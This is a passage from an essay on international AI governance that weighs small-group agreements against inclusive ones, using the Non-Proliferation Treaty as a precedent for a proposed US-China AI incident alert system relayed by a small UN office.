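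The same method would work poorly for biotechnology, because nearly every country would have to take part. Solar geoengineering is an intermediate case, because few states could cool the planet for long but many would expect a say before anyone started.

A small group also has a weaker claim to speak for everyone else. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November 2026, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, CNews reports. China would have less reason to object to a group that included it, but countries outside would still face the risks without any say in the rules. Liberia, for example, would have no seat in a group of AI powers. Its ambassador told the Security Council in September that it could not wait for a total collapse before building collective defences, according to The News International's *UN security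 council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

The two routes can be combined. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other governments won changes, including a stronger promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

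The United States and China could similarly agree on what counts as an AI incident and what an alert must contain, then open the system to others. A small UN office could pass the alerts on to governments that have no hotline to either country, and collect reports from them. It would need few staff and no inspectors, and neither power would have to give the office any information it had not already given the other. In the 1960s, however, both superpowers had a strong interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The closest equivalent today is a shared fear of AI agents that neither government controls, which by the end of November 2026 had led to little more than a promise to call each other.
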